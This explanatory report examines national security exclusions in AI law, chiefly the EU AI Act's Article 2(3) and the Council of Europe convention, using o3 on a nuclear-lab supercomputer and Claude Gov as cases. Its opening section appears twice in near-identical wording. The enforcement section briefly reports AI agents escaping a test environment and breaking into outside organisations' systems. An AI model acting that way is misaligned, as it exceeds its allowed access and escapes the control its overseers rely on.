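# National security and military exclusions in AI governance instruments

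## What an exclusion is and what counts as international review

Since about 2019, governments and international bodies have written many rules for artificial intelligence: statutes, a treaty, guidance for civil servants, summit declarations and UN resolutions. Most of them leave out military, defence or national security activity. An exclusion is a provision that removes an activity, system or subject from an instrument's scope, so that the instrument's duties do not apply to it. Such provisions are long-standing and common, and also appear in trade agreements and data protection laws. They cause a particular difficulty with AI because armed forces and weapons laboratories use much the same models as everybody else.

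OpenAI's o3 illustrates most of the difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI sold o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, to anyone with a paid ChatGPT account. By August of that year o3 was also running on Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico that its owner had moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects its scientists would study there, and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI had promised "o1 or another o-series model", meaning a model from its commercial line. According to a passage from Keating's (2026) *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed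 guards and locked metal briefcases that held the model's weights.

Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, so the deployment has a military purpose but is not on a military network in the strict sense. The laboratory did not say whether OpenAI had adjusted the weights for the classified copy. It is reasonable to guess that the two copies are the same, but this is unconfirmed.

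The armed forces have since followed. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the US Department of Defense (which now uses the name War Department), lists eight companies that will deploy AI on its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. When *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) covered the agreements in May, the models' arrival date was unclear. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that commercial frontier models were in use on both classified and unclassified military systems.

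### Model, weights, system, lifecycle

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, which is why OpenAI sent guards with the briefcases that held the weights.

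An AI system is the working product around one or more models, including the interface, the filters, the standing instructions, the tools the model may use, and the rules on who may log in. ChatGPT is a system, and so is GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for office work with AI. The distinction between systems and models matters legally because some instruments regulate systems, some regulate models, and the EU AI Act regulates both, with a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of training and testing them. The set of frontier models changes fast. For example, o3 was at the frontier in the spring of 2025 and has long since dropped behind.

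A model's lifecycle begins when a developer trains it on a very large body of data. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests (fine-tuning), and tests it. The developer's own staff often use it for weeks or months before anyone outside does (internal deployment). After release, customers adapt the model, and the developer updates it and eventually withdraws it.

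Dual use means having both civilian and military or security uses. With AI, the military use can enter the lifecycle at different points. On Venado, it came after OpenAI had trained and released the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it earlier. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the US government, describes "Claude Gov" models for national security customers and a fine-tuned version for classified networks. These models refuse less often when a user asks for help with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. This is a litigant's own account, though Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent this detail.

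### Why AI raises the matter more than most products

Military aircraft and airliners are separate machines, so a safety regime that excludes military types still covers airliners. The Pentagon, by contrast, gets its language models mostly by buying what companies have already built for the general market. In July 2025 it took on Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). According to Anthropic, the agreements had ceilings of $200 million each and the Pentagon described the approach as "commercial-first".

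Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent and other reporters that the lead among developers changes every month, "maybe every week", so the department wants several vendors and the freedom to switch. When Anthropic would not drop its ban on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a supply chain risk. The department had stopped using Claude altogether by the time MeriTalk published *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. If the department can replace its main supplier within months, it is buying something close to a commodity. One official told Vincent that a paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which suggests that the commercial side of the market is ahead.

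The United States is the best documented case, but not the only one. NATO's core institutions use OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports a volume of up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

Military versions of AI models differ from the civilian ones to varying degrees. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that it supplies no "guardrails off" models, serves its models only from the cloud, and runs the safety filters itself. Anthropic described having less control over its product. Newsday (2026) reported that the company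 told an appeals court it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks. Less passes from the military versions back to the civilian ones. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI commits not to train its public models on data from that platform.

Like AI, satellites, encryption and computer chips are dual use. I think AI models differ mainly in that a copy costs almost nothing and a modest amount of extra training turns a civilian copy into a military one. Both versions share the original training, which is the expensive and risky part of the work.

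## What an exclusion is and what counts as international review

Since about 2019, governments and international bodies have written many rules for artificial intelligence, in the form of statutes, a treaty, guidance for civil servants, summit declarations and UN resolutions. Most of them leave out military, defence or national security activity. An exclusion is a provision that removes an activity, system or subject from an instrument's scope, so that the instrument's duties do not apply to it. Exclusions have long been common, including in trade agreements and data protection laws. They cause a particular difficulty with AI because armed forces and weapons laboratories use much the same models as everybody else.

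OpenAI's o3 illustrates most of the difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI sold o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, to anyone with a paid ChatGPT account. By August, o3 was also running on Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico that its operator had moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects its scientists would study there, and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI had promised "o1 or another o-series model", meaning a model from its commercial line. Keating (2026) reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal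 briefcases that held the model's weights.

Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, so the network serves a military purpose but does not belong to the armed forces. It is a fair guess that the two copies are the same, but the laboratory did not state whether OpenAI had adjusted the weights for the classified one.

The armed forces have since followed. The War Department (the name the US Department of Defense now uses) lists eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that will deploy AI on its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. When *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) covered the agreements in May, it was unclear when the models would arrive. By September, the military was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems, according to *DOD poised to move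 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Model, weights, system, lifecycle

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only a little from rules that a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

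An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, including the interface, filters, standing instructions, tools the model may use, and rules on who may log in. ChatGPT and GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for generative AI, are both systems. The distinction between systems and models matters legally because some instruments regulate systems, some regulate models, and the EU AI Act regulates both, with a separate category of general-purpose AI models for those that can do a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of training and testing them. Which models qualify changes quickly; o3 was at the frontier in spring 2025 and has long since fallen behind.

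An AI model's lifecycle runs from its first training run to its retirement. The developer trains the model on a very large body of data, fine-tunes it (trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests), and tests it. Often the developer's own staff use the model before anyone outside does, which is called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model, customers adapt it, and the developer updates it and later withdraws it.

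Dual use means having both civilian and military or security uses. An AI model's military use can enter its lifecycle at different points. On Venado, it came after OpenAI had trained and released the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought it in earlier. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US government, describes "Claude Gov" models for national security customers and a fine-tuned version for classified networks. Claude Gov refuses less often when a user asks for help with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. This is a litigant's own account, though Anthropic seems to have little to gain by inventing the detail.

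### Why AI raises the matter more than most products

A safety regime for aircraft can exclude fighter jets and still cover airliners, because they are separate machines. Language models don't divide like that, because the Pentagon buys them from companies that built them for the general market. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department took on Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work in July 2025. According to Anthropic, the agreements with the other three had ceilings of $200 million each. The department described its approach as "commercial-first".

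Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent and other reporters that the department wants several vendors at once because the lead among developers changes every month, "maybe every week". The department has already had to switch suppliers. Anthropic would not drop its ban on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department had stopped using Claude altogether. A customer that can replace its main supplier within months is buying something close to a commodity. One official told Vincent that a paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which suggests that commercial tools are ahead of the government's.

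The United States is the best documented case, but NATO also buys commercial AI. Its core institutions use OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports usage of up to 300 billion tokens (word fragments that models read and write) a month.

Military copies of AI models differ from civilian ones to varying degrees. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it supplies no "guardrails off" models, serves its models only from the cloud, and runs the safety filters itself. Anthropic has described having less control over its product. It told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate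 Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday (2026) reported. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI also committed not to train its public models on data from that platform.

AI is dual use, like satellites, encryption and computer chips. But copying a model costs almost nothing, and a modest amount of extra training can turn a civilian copy into a military one. The original training, which is the expensive part, serves both uses.

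### Five ways to leave security activity out

Drafters have five ways of doing it, and Venado would fare differently under each.

An exclusion can depend on the purpose of use. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Such a test would exclude OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but still cover the o3 behind ChatGPT. However, someone has to establish the purpose, and a general-purpose model rarely has just one.

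An exclusion that names a protected interest covers more. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Such activities need not be military, or even governmental. A state could argue that a private company's training run serves its national security before the model has any military use. Whether the argument succeeds depends heavily on who judges it. Lawyers call an exclusion self-judging if the state that invokes it also decides whether it applies.

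American guidance has tended to define the exclusion by the computer system on which AI is used. US law has a category called national security systems, which covers government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, and federal rules on AI treat these systems separately. This is the easiest test to apply, because a network either is classified or isn't. It also produces odd results, since a model that summarises the same report on two computers in one building can come under two sets of rules.

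A limit on a forum's mandate works differently because it doesn't release anyone from a duty. It means that the delegates or experts have no authority to take up the subject. The mandate of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, for instance, covers only the non-military domain. States might discuss military AI elsewhere or not at all.

Instruments that don't mention security or the military are the hardest to interpret. A binding law that doesn't mention security would ordinarily be read as covering the army along with everyone else. If a voluntary declaration doesn't mention the army, defence ministries are probably free to assume it doesn't apply to them, and no court will rule otherwise.

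### Three things that resemble an exclusion

Human rights law often lets a state limit a right for the sake of national security. The standard example is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state may interfere with private life if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including national security. The right still binds the intelligence service, so the government has to defend the particular measure, and the court in Strasbourg can reject the defence. When an instrument excludes national security activities, the government does not have to defend them, at least under that instrument.

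An exclusion is part of a treaty's text and applies to every party, whereas a reservation is a statement by which one state, when it signs or ratifies the treaty, removes or changes the effect of certain provisions for itself. Article 34 of the Council of Europe convention forbids all reservations except one about federal states, so a government that wants more freedom for its security services has to rely on the exclusions in Article 3.

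Under confidentiality rules, the duty still applies, but fewer people learn the result. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may enter a plant but must protect the confidentiality of what they see there. The host can also cover unrelated equipment while the inspectors verify what they came to check, an arrangement known as managed access. Secrecy and review have therefore coexisted in at least one sensitive field, which matters because people who defend broad exclusions often give secrecy as the reason.

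### Four grades of international review

International review means examination of a state's or developer's AI activity by a body that the state, or the developer's home state, does not control. A British government institute's testing of an American company's model counts because Washington does not control the institute. OpenAI keeps cleared engineers and its own classifiers in the Pentagon deployment to check that its contractual limits are followed, and Pentagon policy requires testing of autonomous weapons before deployment. Both may be valuable, but neither is international. Review by the US courts that heard Anthropic's case is not international either, even if they are independent of the Pentagon. On 25 September 2026, MeriTalk reported, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one.

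Review comes in four grades, according to how much the reviewer gets to see:

- Reporting. The state or developer writes an account of itself and hands it over. Parties to the Council of Europe convention owe such a report within two years of joining and periodically after that.
- Expert assessment. Outside specialists gather the available evidence and publish a judgement, usually with no right to demand anything.
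- Peer questioning. Governments put questions to one another about their conduct, as they do over human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. An evasive answer has a diplomatic cost, though often a small one.
- Testing or inspection. The reviewer runs the model, or enters the site, and does not have to take the host's word.

A security exclusion does not affect these forms of review equally. Experts can assess a military programme from public sources even if its owner does not cooperate. A tester can buy access to the public version of a model without asking any defence ministry, but findings about its refusals may not apply to a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less.

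### Four questions for any instrument

Exclusions differ enough in wording that comparing them needs a fixed set of questions.

1. Who is bound? It may be states, public agencies, companies or nobody, since many declarations are voluntary.
2. What is left out: a use, an interest, a class of computer, a topic? And does the exclusion cover the model or only the system built on it?
3. Who decides whether a given activity falls within the exclusion?
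4. What reviewer would otherwise have looked, and with which of the four grades of review?

Skipping the last question makes some exclusions look more important than they are. A security exclusion, however broad, does not reduce international review if the instrument sets up no reviewer. Where a reviewer has real powers, even a narrow exclusion can reduce it substantially. o3 had at least one candidate reviewer, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models on the EU market and which the United States does not control. The office would be concerned with the model that OpenAI sells in Europe, so the copy in New Mexico matters only if a security use of one copy can exempt the others from review.

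## The EU AI Act: systems used only for military or security purposes

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies or agencies that develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. Some fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Article 2 defines who and what the Act covers, and its third paragraph contains the security exclusion. An amending law adopted in the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a thirteenth, but left the 2024 wording of the third in force.

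### The clauses of Article 2(3)

The Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law", and it "shall not, in any event, affect the competences of the Member States" on national security. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states alone. This clause therefore protects a government's freedom to act with whatever tool it chooses, rather than listing products or uses. It also covers any body that the government entrusts with the task, such as a company that runs software for an intelligence service. However, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security.

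The clause that matters most in practice excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". "In so far" ties the exclusion to a particular use, so the Act can exempt a product's military use but still apply when a town hall uses the same product. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it can cover off-the-shelf software that an army uses unaltered. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a weapons manufacturer or a cloud company as well as a ministry.

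The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. Recital 22, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, explains that an EU company could otherwise send its data to a contractor overseas, have a high-risk system process it there, and receive the results. (Recitals guide courts in reading an EU law's articles but create no duties themselves.) Without an exception, the rule on output would also cover an American firm that analyses satellite pictures in Virginia and sends a European general staff a list of vehicles. The remaining clause of Article 2(3) therefore excludes systems that are neither on the EU market nor in service there, provided that the recipients use the output only for military, defence or national security purposes. That condition would fail if the general staff forwarded the list to customs officers.

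### Systems with two purposes, or a new one

Under Recital 24, a system offered for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, and its provider must make it comply. The recital groups law enforcement and public security with civilian and humanitarian purposes, so a firm that markets one face recognition package to both armies and police forces can't rely on the exclusion for that package. An army that buys the package can still use it for military purposes, because the recital preserves that freedom for defence and security bodies even when the system is in scope.

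The Act can start or stop applying to a system when its purpose changes. If an army lends a rescue service its software for analysing drone footage after an earthquake, the Act covers the software for the length of the loan, because the recital includes non-military uses whether they happen "temporarily or permanently". Whoever uses the software for the new purpose, here the rescue service, must make it comply unless it already does. Conversely, a system that a company sold to hospitals falls outside the Act to the extent that an army uses it for military purposes.

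The exclusion is coherent on paper, but in practice it depends heavily on how products are labelled. Article 2 does not require anyone to tell an authority that a product is for military use only, so a provider can rely on the exclusion without anyone outside the sale knowing. A company could also sell defence and public safety editions of the same software and keep the defence edition outside the Act, even if the two share nearly all their code.

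### "AI systems" but not "AI models"

The security exclusion covers "AI systems", while two research exclusions in the same article also cover "AI models". Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on "AI systems or AI models" before their release. Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the amended Act that the company checked against the official consolidated text, has this wording for all three exclusions.

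It is unclear whether the legislators meant to leave models out of the security exclusion. In a 2021 draft, all three exclusions mentioned only systems, and drafters later added models to the research exclusions but not to the security one. Recital 24 also refers to systems throughout, which makes an oversight less likely, though parts of the recital are older than the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

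Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act also covers anyone "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". If a ministry uses a product built on such a model only for defence, the Act does not apply to the product but still applies to the model.

Even if the security exclusion mentioned models, it would not cover a model on general sale, because a model that millions of people can buy access to is not exclusively military. OpenAI therefore keeps its duties for the o3 it sells in Europe, whatever Los Alamos does with its own copy. However, the Commission can examine only the commercial version. If a European army fine-tuned a copy on a classified network, its government could invoke the competence clause against any request to see it, and the Commission would not learn what the extra training had changed.

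The wording matters more for a model that somebody made only for defence. The exclusion for exclusive military purposes doesn't cover it, at least literally, so everything depends on whether anyone ever placed it on the market. The Act defines that as the first supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Three situations are worth separating:

- An army laboratory trains a model and keeps it. Nobody has supplied it commercially, so the model rules do not apply. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that are merely "put into service", but it has no such wording for models.
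- A company builds a general-purpose model for one European defence ministry and sells it to nobody else. This looks like a commercial supply on the EU market. Read literally, the company owes the same documents as any other provider, including a public summary of the training data. The ministry would surely answer that publishing such a summary affects its national security competence, and it is hard to imagine the Commission insisting. No case has tested the point.
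- An American company sells a model only to American agencies, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. It never reaches the EU market, so the Act would not apply even if Article 2(3) did not exist.

The Act's model-level rules cover only general-purpose models, so they do not apply to a model that can do only one thing, such as recognising submarines by their sound.

The research exclusion in Article 2(8) has a larger effect on frontier AI than the military exclusion, because it covers nearly everything a developer does before release, for both civilian and defence customers. A company could train and test a model with a defence ministry for a year, and that work would fall outside the Act without either of them having to claim a military or security purpose.

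### What a frontier model inside the Act has to undergo

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) draws on the Commission's guidance to set out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then, such as o3.

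The most capable models belong to a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the large-scale risks it creates
- document serious incidents and report them
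- protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it against cyberattack.

An open licence does not remove these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the harms that the Commission wants providers to address. Armies and intelligence services are interested in much the same areas, so reviewing the commercial version of a model can reveal a good deal about the version a military user gets.

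Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

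The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 92 lets it require access to the model, including source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

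A recall would affect armies less than other customers. Recital 24 preserves their freedom to use AI systems for defence, so an army with its own copy of a recalled model's weights could probably keep running the model. An army that relied on the developer's servers might lose access along with everyone else.

The amendments of July 2026 added powers to inspect AI systems, but not models. Where one company made both the model and the product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now generally the sole supervisor of the product as well. Its officials may enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff, but only on premises "located in the Union", which excludes the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic.

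So the Commission has the legal power to test any frontier model on the EU market, and testing is the most demanding grade of international review. Its capacity to run such tests is less certain. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is still building its own secure environments for examining advanced models. It has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, whom Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* identifies as Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

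### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

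The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is false or misleading. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding.

The harder cases came from that summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During Anthropic's tests, Claude got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Constantin had not independently verified the report.

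On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. The companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had still learned of some from the press, and Virkkunen thought that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports her remarks.

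OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or, if not then, in January. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. As of December 2026, it had not penalised anyone.

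The legal dispute in these cases is about the research exclusion in Article 2(8). Some lawyers argue that it puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach because the models were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

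The text partly supports both sides. The Act still covers "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) excepts from the exclusion. But elsewhere the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of high-risk systems with a written testing plan, and an accidental break-in does not fit that description well. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would mean little if the Act never covered anything before release. This argument probably works only against a company that already has such a model on the EU market, as both of these companies do.

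None of the Commission's disclosures about the requests concern a military or intelligence use. If one of the escaped agents had been running a test for a defence ministry, the company could also have relied on Article 2(3). It would have had to argue that the whole test system served only defence purposes, and the Commission could have replied that the exclusion does not cover the model.

### One model, from the army to the border police

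Suppose a company sells a large text and image model across the EU. A contractor adapts it for an army, which uses the system to sort drone footage and rank the people in it by how suspicious their movements look. Two years later, the interior ministry borrows the system for the border police, who use it to decide whom to stop.

At the start, only the model is at issue. Its developer must meet the obligations for systemic-risk models if the model is large enough, and the AI Office can ask the developer questions or test the model.

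The Act does not cover the army's system. The exclusion applies whatever kind of body is involved, so the contractor does not have to produce a risk assessment or documentation under the Act, even though it built the system commercially. The model's developer must still report serious incidents with the model, but it may not hear of any if the army runs its copy on a closed network. The developer could have as little control there as Anthropic says it had over Claude at the Pentagon.

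Lending the system to the border police brings it back under the Act, because deciding whom to stop at a border is police work. Recital 24 makes the border police, as the user, responsible for compliance. This is difficult for them because the contractor and the army hold the technical records, some of which may be classified. The system might also count as high-risk, since Annex III puts many uses in policing and border control in that category, which has requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

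The 2026 amendments postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Before that date, only some of the Act's rules would apply to the loan, chiefly its outright bans, which have exceptions for the police. Even afterwards, a system already in service stays exempt for a while unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a system's years of army service would qualify it for this grace period, since the Act did not apply to it then.

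A national authority supervises the system here, because a contractor built it on someone else's model. The AI Office supervises a system only if the same company or corporate group built both the system and the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The authority that checks the border police therefore belongs to the same state as they do, and its work is not international review. If the model's developer had also built the system, the AI Office, a body outside the state, would normally have supervised it, with a national authority helping when it needed access to a public body's data.

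The government could also declare that the border operation protects national security, for instance because a hostile neighbour is deliberately sending people across. If that claim holds, the system is outside the Act again. Either way, it will be outside the Act once the loan ends and the system returns to the army.

### Objections and the governments' reply

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, endorsed by European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other civil-society groups, criticised the 2021 draft for excluding systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". One objection was that the draft did not define a military purpose. Without a definition, it is unclear whether soldiers on a peacekeeping mission who scan a crowd with face recognition are using it for a military purpose,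 or whether a civilian agency doing the same on that mission would be. The final text does not define the term either.

The groups' main argument was that nobody can say in advance that a technology will be used only for national security. They cited Pegasus, the phone spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally for national security, but which police forces allegedly used too, with human rights violations in many countries. They also feared that a government could cite national security to revive a practice that the Act bans. They argued that the Act's requirements are basic, mostly that a system should be accurate, robust and secure, and that it makes little sense to drop them where mistakes do the most harm. They proposed to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and to allow security exemptions only case by case,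 where strictly necessary and proportionate.

The final text of the EU AI Act went against critics of the draft on nearly every point. For example, they had asked whether the Act would cover systems that a private firm develops on its own initiative and then offers to armies, and the final text excludes such systems. It does keep the draft's rule that a military system comes back into scope when somebody uses it for other purposes.

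Statewatch's *Automating Authority* criticises the final law from a similar position. It objects less to the military exclusion than to the treatment of police and border systems that remain under the Act. Providers can decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk, much of the testing and use is secret, and large EU databases are exempt until 2030. Statewatch also expects litigation over the scope of the national security exemption. The border police example partly supports its criticism, since the loan brings the system back under the Act but has little effect for several years.

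Recital 24 gives the governments' reasons for the exclusion. For defence, the reason is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. For national security, the reasons are that the Treaty on European Union leaves the subject to the member states, and that the work has its own "specific nature and operational needs" and is covered by national rules.

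The treaty argument is the stronger one, because EU legislators cannot regulate what the treaties put outside their powers, however sensible the regulation would be. But the Act is mostly a law about products on a market, which is an EU matter, and the civil-society groups were right that a rule on a product's accuracy need not dictate security policy. The argument from international law is weaker. The laws of war may well be the right framework for a decision to fire, but they contain nothing like a duty to document a model's training or report its failures to an outside body, so they do not replace the AI Office's oversight.

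Both sets of critics were writing about surveillance and policing, where the exclusion matters most. The danger they describe is much smaller for frontier models, because the Act regulates models separately from systems and a ministry's purchase does not release the developer from its duties. A government that wanted to shield a commercial model from EU supervision altogether would have to rely on the competence clause and argue that supervising a private company's product affects the country's national security.

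## The Council of Europe convention: national security, defence and research

That argument would be easier to make under the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, whose security exclusion depends on the interest that an activity protects. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU members, but it is separate from the EU. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court that applies it. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Framework Convention places duties on states, not directly on companies, and had not entered into force by late October 2026.

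The convention covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Unlike the EU AI Act, it has no separate rules for general-purpose models. But the Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) counts building a model and fine-tuning an existing one among these activities, so in principle the convention covers a frontier developer's training run.

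According to the Explanatory Report, the convention creates no new human rights. It obliges each party to protect existing ones through records that let people contest a decision, a body that takes complaints, risk assessments throughout an AI system's lifecycle, and independent oversight. When a state excludes an activity from the convention, the people affected keep their rights but lose the convention's guarantee of the records and complaints body that would help them prove a violation.

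### The three exclusions in Article 3

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is a permission, so a government may still apply the convention to its intelligence service, and Article 22 leaves every party free to protect people more than the convention requires. A government that uses the permission doesn't have to announce it or give reasons. Article 36 lists what the Secretary General must pass on to the other parties, including each party's declaration about companies, but it doesn't mention paragraph 2.

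The permission to exempt national security activities comes "with the understanding" that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. The words "related to" are broad enough that a government could plausibly apply them to protecting a company's model weights from foreign spies. The provision does not include the AI Act's word "exclusively" or specify who decides whether an activity qualifies.

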